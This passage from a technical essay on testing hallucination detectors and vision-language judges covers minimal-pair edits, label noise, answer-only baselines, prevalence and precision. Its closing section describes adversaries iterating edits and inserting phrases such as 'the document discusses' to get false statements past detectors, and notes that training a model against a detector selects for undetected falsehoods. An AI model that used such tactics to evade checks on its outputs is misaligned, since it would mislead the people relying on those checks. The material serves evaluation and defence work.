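The formula depends on three assumptions. First, the picture must affect the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of it agrees with the claim. Second, the correct and corrupted texts must be equally plausible without the picture, and the judge must score them by the same rule. Third, when the judge misreads the original picture, its mistake must never match the false detail in the text.

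The last assumption fails when a detail has only two possible values, because every misreading then gives the other value. Suppose a judge reads a yes-or-no detail correctly in 80% of the original pictures and, independently, in 80% of the edited ones. Its reading changes when it is right both times or wrong both times, which happens in 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of cases. If the control edit causes no flips, the formula gives 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12, even though the edited pictures are as easy to read as the originals.

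### Results for nine judges

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. Two of the datasets are very small, with 16 and 22 cases. The table gives the results for the two larger ones, ChartQA (100 cases) and HallusionBench (104).

| Judge | ChartQA: VGS | ChartQA: errors detected | HallusionBench: VGS | HallusionBench: errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
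| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

The error-detection rate is higher than VGS in all 18 comparisons. Across all four datasets, it is at least as high in 35 of 36 comparisons, and the exception comes from the dataset with 16 cases. The researchers had noticed this pattern before they derived the theory, so they predicted the result for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. The prediction held on all four datasets, although the theory doesn't guarantee the pattern on HallusionBench, which uses yes-or-no details.

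The clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision on the 22 maps of US states. It always scored the correct text higher than the corrupted text, so its error-detection rate was 1.00. But its verdict never changed when the researchers edited the map, so its VGS was 0.00. Someone who saw only the VGS might conclude that the model ignored the maps.

Khanbayov and Kurban trace this result to the threshold. The judge's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 after the edit without changing a verdict. They don't specify which text these averages are for, so it's unclear whether the score moved in the right direction. It should fall for the correct text, which the edit makes false, but rise for the corrupted text, which the edit makes true and which VGS is supposed to track.

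The threshold may also affect the other results. The error-detection rate compares scores, while VGS counts changes of verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that, on the two larger datasets, the typical judge changed its verdict on only about 54% of the edits whose detail it could otherwise read. Some of the other 46% may have changed the judge's score without moving it across the threshold.

The paper also lists six "certified" false alarms, in which a judge had a VGS below 0.20 but detected more than half of the errors. The detection rate is clearly above 0.5 in only two of them, the Llama result on the maps and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.71 on HallusionBench. The other four rates are close enough to 0.5 that chance could explain the difference.

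There is no direct evidence that judges kept their verdicts because the edits were too faint. Khanbayov and Kurban changed the height of chart bars by different amounts and expected judges to change their verdicts more often when the edit was larger. Three of the four judges did not, and the fourth did so only very slightly more often.

### From pictures to text

The upper limit on VGS also applies to text. The verdict can't change if the edit is in a part of the ferry report that is past the classifier's input limit or that a judge skips. A tester who runs all four combinations of answer and report also has the data for both of Khanbayov and Kurban's measures, except for the control edit. Checking both answers against the original report gives the error-detection rate, and switching the report while keeping the answer the same gives the flip rate for VGS.

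Some evidence suggests that small edits are harder to catch in text. Aarnes and Setty grouped their edited claims by how much the number had changed. The untrained Qwen3-8B was right on 88% of claims where the number changed by up to 10%, and on 97% where it changed by more than 100%. These groups also include claims that were false before the edit, so the effect on flips may be larger or smaller by an unknown amount.

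The assumption that the text alone does not reveal the error is harder to meet without pictures. Language models know a great deal about the world, so a corrupted answer may look wrong to them before they read the source. Khanbayov and Kurban had this problem even with pictures. In an early version of the map test, judges without the map found nearly every error because the false state capital was rarely among the options in the question. Testers of text detectors should therefore also measure the error-detection rate without the source. They should also avoid the formula for negations and other edits with only two possible values.

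A tester can check more directly whether a detector ignores its source by replacing the source with an unrelated one. Removing the source is less informative. When Khanbayov and Kurban blanked the picture, the four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts, but they changed only 57% when they received the wrong picture, so they were reacting partly to the absence of any picture. For the ferry answer, the tester could supply a report about a football match, which supports none of the answer's statements. A detector that still passes the answer is not checking it against the report.

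## Whether the pairs are valid and resemble real errors

The tester may have labelled some versions incorrectly, which would make all the rates above unreliable. The edits may also differ from the mistakes language models make, in which case the rates may not apply to a detector in everyday use.

### What wrong labels do to the rates

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs, but in ten of them the edited version is labelled unsound when it is still sound. The rule that turns "may have caused" into "may not have caused" produces pairs like this. A perfect detector passes both versions in these ten pairs, and the test counts ten misses. The program that passes only sentences copied from the source flags all 100 edited versions, so it gets a perfect score and ranks above the perfect detector.

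The effect on J is easier to predict. If both versions in a pair are really sound, a detector should flag them about equally often, and the pair adds nothing to J on average. The same happens if the base answer already contained an error, because then both versions are unsound. If a share m of the pairs has one wrong label:

measured J = (1 − m) × true J

A detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 has a true J of 0.50. If 10% of the edits fail to introduce an error, its measured sensitivity is 0.75 and its measured J is 0.45. If its verdicts on the two versions are independent, its flip rate falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, because it often changes its verdict even when both versions are sound.

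Wrong labels on sound variants also penalise good detectors. If one paraphrase in ten changes the meaning, a perfect detector will appear to have an unwarranted flip rate of 10%, while one that never changes its verdict will have a rate of 0%.

Edits made by a language model often fail, and in one ReFACT batch under 60% of the generated corruptions passed human checks. *HaluEval* (2023), which introduced a benchmark of wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote on instruction, warns that such answers need quality control even after automatic filtering. In *Lynx* (2024), Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues had experts check 200 answers from their benchmark HaluBench, where GPT-4o had made the unsound answers by editing correct ones. The experts agreed with 94% of the labels. That is good for single answers, but a pair needs two correct labels. If 6% of labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent,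 about 12% of pairs contain at least one wrong label.

### Language models as label checkers

Checking every pair by hand is slow, so a tester might ask a language model to do it. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, with one sentence in each pair labelled "acceptable". For 348 English pairs, about 20 people per pair had already chosen the sentence they found more natural. Tang and Qu counted 19 of these pairs as doubtful because no more than half of the people chose the sentence labelled acceptable.

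Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked the same pairs, either by choosing one sentence from each pair or by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5.

| Checker | Agreement with the majority of people | Doubtful pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, choosing a sentence | 94–95% | 9–20% |
| Language models, rating each sentence | 81–90% | 38–52% |
| One person | 87% | 47% |
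| Majority of five people | 93% | 44% |

The models that chose a sentence agreed with people slightly more often than a panel of five did, but they caught fewer than half as many doubtful pairs as one person. Both results are possible because doubtful pairs are rare. A checker that approved every label would agree with people on about 94.5% of the pairs and catch no doubtful ones. With only 19 doubtful pairs, the exact catch rates are uncertain. On a larger set in Quebec French, with 112 doubtful pairs, the gap was much smaller, with the models catching 38 to 46% and one person catching 50%.

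Tang and Qu also tested the effect of deleting pairs that a model rejects. They used Gemini's separate ratings to decide which pairs to delete, and measured the accuracy of ten small open models on the English and French pairs. Among pairs that people supported, the models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those Gemini had rejected than on those it had accepted. Part of this gap is ordinary difficulty, since the models were also 13.7 points less accurate on pairs that one person had rejected. But deleting Gemini's rejects raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random did not raise it. In a repeat with Dutch sentences, the gap was 13.4 points.

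These pairs concern grammar, so only some of this applies to pairs about facts. The same arithmetic applies, so if most labels are right, high agreement is weak evidence that a checker can find the wrong ones. The catch rates would probably be different. People disagree about grammar because of dialect and taste, and no document can settle the matter, but anyone can look up the number of treated passengers in the ferry report. A current model should find it much easier to confirm that "five" is wrong than to predict which sentences native speakers will dislike.

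The bias towards easy pairs is more likely to carry over. Tang and Qu suggest that the checker and the tested models prefer the same sentences because they learned from similar text. Language models that judge facts could also miss the same differences. A checker that treats "may have caused" and "caused" as equivalent would reject that pair as a failed edit, and the test would lose a pair that could have exposed the same weakness in other models.

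Some direct evidence of this comes from hallucination detection. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about supplied documents. (This is a different team from the one that tested judges of scientific claims.) People and a language-model judge each labelled the answers, and their labels agreed on 74.9% of them. The next table shows how two detectors scored against each set of labels.

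| Detector | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with three worked examples | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 72.7% | 68.5% |

The two detectors are about equally good when scored against the human labels, but against the judge's labels one looks nearly perfect and the other mediocre. This case is extreme because the judge's labels apparently came from the same judge with a simpler prompt, so its verdicts were bound to match them. A checker from another developer should distort the results less, but Tang and Qu found their gap even though their checkers and the models they tested came from different developers.

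Tang and Qu advise having human judges review the pairs a model rejects instead of deleting them. For tests of detectors, people should also check a random sample of the pairs the model accepts, because the accepted pairs will include any failed edits it missed.

### Clues that do not require the source

Even with correct labels, a detector may be able to pick out the unsound version without comparing it with the source. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to measure this with the text-similarity baseline that reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. It turns each answer into a list of word counts in which rare words weigh more. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none:

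score = cos(hallucinated answer, reference answer)

The baseline has no access to any model's hidden states, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a probe with a similar AUROC may be responding only to wording. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

However, the formula requires the text of both answers, and a detector in use is given only one. The 0.98 is evidence that HaluEval's wrong answers differ in wording from its correct ones, but not that a program could recognise a wrong answer without the correct one to compare it with.

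Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained a probe entirely on artificial edits, such as swapped names, changed numbers and reversed negations. The probe learned from the difference between a model's hidden states for an answer and for its corrupted copy. Its AUROC was only 0.571 on RAGTruth, whose errors occurred naturally. Two probes trained on human labels of RAGTruth's own errors did worse, at 0.46 and 0.47. The errors can be detected, since the judges that Liu and colleagues tested on RAGTruth had a balanced accuracy of about 83%. The edit-trained probe's low score therefore seems to reflect a weakness of these probes on this benchmark, whatever their training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tables also conflict, since the edit-trained probe scores 0.54 on HaluEval in one place and 0.97 in another.

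Hussain and Kantarcioglu misclassify HaluBench, which affects their paper's main contrast. They group it with RAGTruth as a benchmark of freely generated answers, and treat the best probes' AUROC of 0.91 on it as real detection ability. According to Ravi and colleagues, though, about 10,000 of HaluBench's 15,000 answers come from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four question sets, where the sound answers are the reference answers and GPT-4o edited others to make them unsound. Only the 900 answers from RAGTruth, about 6% of the total, contain errors that a model made without being told to. The 0.91 therefore mostly measures detection of manufactured errors, unless the 500 answers used in the test were a very unusual sample.

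Ravi and colleagues drew separate questions for HaluBench's edited and unedited answers, so the answers don't form pairs. A detector can exploit any consistent difference between GPT-4o's edits and the reference answers. In one published example, the question defines a ratio of a company's revenue to its fixed assets, and the unsound answer is "3.7%". A reader might suspect that answer because of its percent sign, without checking the company's accounts.

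True pairs remove many such clues, and those that remain are in and around the edited words. Some edits contradict another sentence in the answer, and others put an odd word in a familiar phrase, such as "osmotic disequilibrium" in ReFACT. A language model asked to change one fact may also rephrase the sentence around it, leaving traces of its own style.

Writing style can perfectly predict which text in a pair contains errors. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used language models to add errors to human-written news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh. Only the altered articles contained machine writing, so a detector could get every label right by recognising it. In the Russian tests, detectors responded to signs of machine writing as well as to falsehood, in proportions that varied by detector.

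The best way to control for style is to have the same model write both the erroneous and the correct variant. Under otherwise identical instructions, it could change "three" to "five" in the erroneous version and "failure" to "breakdown" in the correct one. A detector that reacts to the model's style will flag both.

Testers can also change the editing model. *HalluPeer* (2026) presents detectors trained on peer reviews into which Qwen3-32B had inserted errors. On reviews where Mistral or Llama models had inserted the errors, F1 on the main task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The detectors were evidently not relying on patterns specific to Qwen's edits, but they could still be relying on patterns that all three models share or that result from the instructions, which stayed the same.

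### An answer-only baseline

A tester can measure how much the edited words give away by training a classifier on the answers alone, without the source. The training and test pairs must come from different records. If the edits leave no clue, the classifier's within-pair ranking rate on the test pairs should be about 50%. A language model that judges the answers without the source is a useful second baseline because it will detect implausible facts that a small classifier misses. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends similarly comparing any new detector with simple classifiers, and testing it on a different dataset from the one used for training.

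Suppose the answer-only classifier ranks 65% of pairs correctly and a detector with access to the source ranks 70% correctly. The detector is 20 points better than chance but only 5 points better than the classifier. It may still have reached 70% by using the source, so the tester should compare its accuracy on the pairs the classifier ranked correctly and the pairs it ranked wrongly. Accuracy should be about the same on both groups if the detector relies on the source, but will be much lower on the wrongly ranked pairs if it relies on the same clues as the classifier.

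This control suits tests where the source determines whether an answer is correct. In a test of factual knowledge, a detector should notice that a ferry is unlikely to have sailed with 2 passengers, so a high answer-only score is not a defect. The four-way design, in which the tester edits both the answer and the report, eliminates the problem.

### Manufactured errors and real ones

Belikova and Rykov divide benchmarks by how their errors arose: naturally in a model's output, under conditions arranged to provoke them, or by construction. Most paired tests belong to the last group. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues argue that manufactured errors are easier to detect and make benchmarks deceptive. Their main evidence is a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned separately on each benchmark. Its F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written the wrong answers on request. On the naturally occurring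 errors in RAGTruth's question-answering part and in TRIVIA+, it was 67.1% and 66.3%. (The paper gives the natural range as 66 to 69%, but the 69% belongs to an untrained judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

However, F1 depends on the share of answers that are unsound, which is half in HaluEval and about 18% and 35% in the other two tests. The next table gives specificities and J values, calculated from the published figures, which do not depend on this share.

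| Detector and benchmark | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, HaluEval | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned, RAGTruth | 67.1% | 70.0% | 91.3% | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned, TRIVIA+ | 66.3% | 77.2% | 70.3% | 0.47 |
| Judge, HaluEval | 82.5% | 87.2% | 75.8% | 0.63 |
| Judge, RAGTruth | 61.7% | 85.6% | 79.5% | 0.65 |
| Judge, TRIVIA+ | 69.4% | 82.1% | 71.1% | 0.53 |

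If half of the answers had been unsound in every test, the fine-tuned detector's F1 on natural errors would have been about 78% and 75%, still far below its F1 on manufactured ones. But the judge's J was slightly higher on RAGTruth's natural errors than on HaluEval's prompted ones, so its 21-point drop in F1 came entirely from prevalence. The obvious explanation is that the fine-tuned model learned how ChatGPT words a wrong answer, while the judge was not trained on such answers. The detector's large gap is therefore a reason to distrust high scores from detectors trained on the same kind of manufactured error as the test, but a much weaker reason to distrust those of judges that work from a prompt.

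HaluEval's wrong answers are also freely written, so none of this measures minimal edits. The closest evidence is from Ravi and colleagues, who trained their detector, Lynx, on 2,400 answers, half of them edited to make them unsound. Training raised the accuracy of the original Llama-3-70B model from 69% to 86% on one set of edited answers and from 85% to 97.5% on another. On RAGTruth, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.2%, slightly below the 82% a detector would get by accepting every answer. Adding 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data raised accuracy on RAGTruth to 85.8%.

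Other detectors have handled the change to real errors better. One detector in *HalluPeer*, trained only on inserted errors, caught all 20 of the genuine errors that annotators had found in 1,161 real peer reviews, but it had a false alarm rate of 22%. With only 20 errors, a detector with a true sensitivity of 83% could catch them all by luck. Aristombayeva and colleagues tested their detectors on 290 false stories that had actually circulated, mixed with 290 true articles, and got F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.88 averaged over the two labels. False stories and newspaper articles may also differ in style, which could account for some of that success.

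### What controlled edits can show

Testers defend manufactured errors on practical and scientific grounds. The practical argument, from Qiu and colleagues, is that natural hallucinations are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label. People also find them hard to label correctly. On TRIVIA+, which has some very long source documents, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time after two rounds of training, and the researchers collected up to six opinions on each sentence. With a checked edit, the tester knows where the error is.

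The scientific reason for using pairs is that natural errors come mixed with other differences. A language model invents details more often when the subject is obscure, so a detector that flags every answer about an obscure subject could do quite well on natural errors without checking anything. On pairs, it would give both answers the same verdict, so its J would be 0. Only a controlled edit can show that a particular word changed the verdict.

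The same example also shows a weakness of paired tests. If obscurity predicts hallucination, a detector that uses it helps its users, but a paired test doesn't measure that benefit. This matters most for probes and sampling methods, because they look for signs that a model was unsure while it was writing, and changing a word afterwards does not recreate that uncertainty. Such a detector can have a low flip rate on edited answers and still catch many real errors.

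Pairs made by correcting a model's real mistakes offer a compromise. The unsound version is then natural, and the comparison still isolates the error. Correction gets harder as the error spreads through the answer, and some kinds of error hardly fit into small edits at all:

- **Omissions.** Restoring what a misleading answer leaves out can take several sentences, and the two versions then differ in length.
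- **Wrong syntheses.** A model may combine passages that don't belong together. In the TRIVIA+ guidelines, an answer about a water polo match has the US team scoring on 3 of its 5 extra-player attempts. The article broke off after "scoring on 3", and the only 5 in it was the team's total number of goals. Correcting the number wouldn't help, because the article never gives one.
- **Detached output.** *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on machine translation, recounts an argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that artificial errors differ fundamentally from real translation hallucinations. Real ones include text that repeats itself and text with little or no connection to the original. No one-word edit separates these from a correct translation.

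A detector could flip correctly on every changed number and date and still miss all of these.

### When errors are rare

A paired test contains one unsound version for every sound one, so its prevalence is always one half. Unsound answers are usually less common in everyday use, so fewer of the flags are correct, as the figures for GPT-6 Sol showed. If π is the prevalence:

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

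The table applies this to 1,000 answers checked by the detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7.

| Unsound answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| 20% | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| 5% | 40 | 285 | 12% |
| 1% | 8 | 297 | 3% |

Flagging every answer, one of the baselines in *HalluScan* (2026), gives a precision equal to the prevalence. At 5% prevalence, the detector in the table has more than twice that precision, but seven in eight of its flags are still wrong. The peer-review detector in *HalluPeer* shows the same effect on real data. If its 22% false alarm rate is per review, it caught 20 errors and raised about 250 false alarms, a precision of about 7%.

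J doesn't reflect this problem. A detector with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.7, and so does one with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. At a prevalence of 5%, the first has a precision of 15% and the second 30%. When errors are rare, precision depends mainly on false alarms on the many sound answers, so a developer needs a separate and precise estimate of specificity. Two false alarms on 200 sound answers give an estimated specificity of 99%, but the 95% interval runs from about 96.4% to 99.9%. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a prevalence of 5%, precision could then be anywhere from 54% to 97%.

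These calculations also assume that the detector's rates are the same in use as in the test. The fine-tuned detector's specificity was 99.9% on HaluEval but 70.3% on TRIVIA+, after separate training for each, so a developer should measure specificity again on real answers. This doesn't require pairs, and most real answers are sound, so a modest sample will contain plenty of them.

### The average edit and the worst one

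A flip rate is an average over the edits the tester happened to make. Someone trying to get a false statement past a detector will look for an edit that works, and the average is weak evidence of whether one exists.

Suppose a tester makes 20 unsound versions of each of 40 answers, and the detector misses 40 of the 800, or 5%. If it misses one version of every answer, an adversary who tries all 20 will succeed with every answer. If all 40 misses belong to two answers, the adversary will succeed with only those two. Average sensitivity is 95% in both cases, but the detector catches every unsound version for 0% of answers in the first case and 95% in the second. Testers with several edits per record can report this share as well as the average. The consistency score for contrast sets uses the same idea.

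Even that share covers only the edits in the test. An adversary can write others, rephrase them, and add text that makes the detector more likely to pass them. In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments, adding the phrase "the document discusses" raised several detectors' scores. If each new attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. An adversary who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

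A developer can run this kind of search without hostile intent. Training a language model to produce answers that a detector passes also selects for any false statements that the detector tends to miss. To estimate how well a detector would withstand such a search, a tester has to run one, state the number of attempts, and have a person check that each answer that passes is still unsound.
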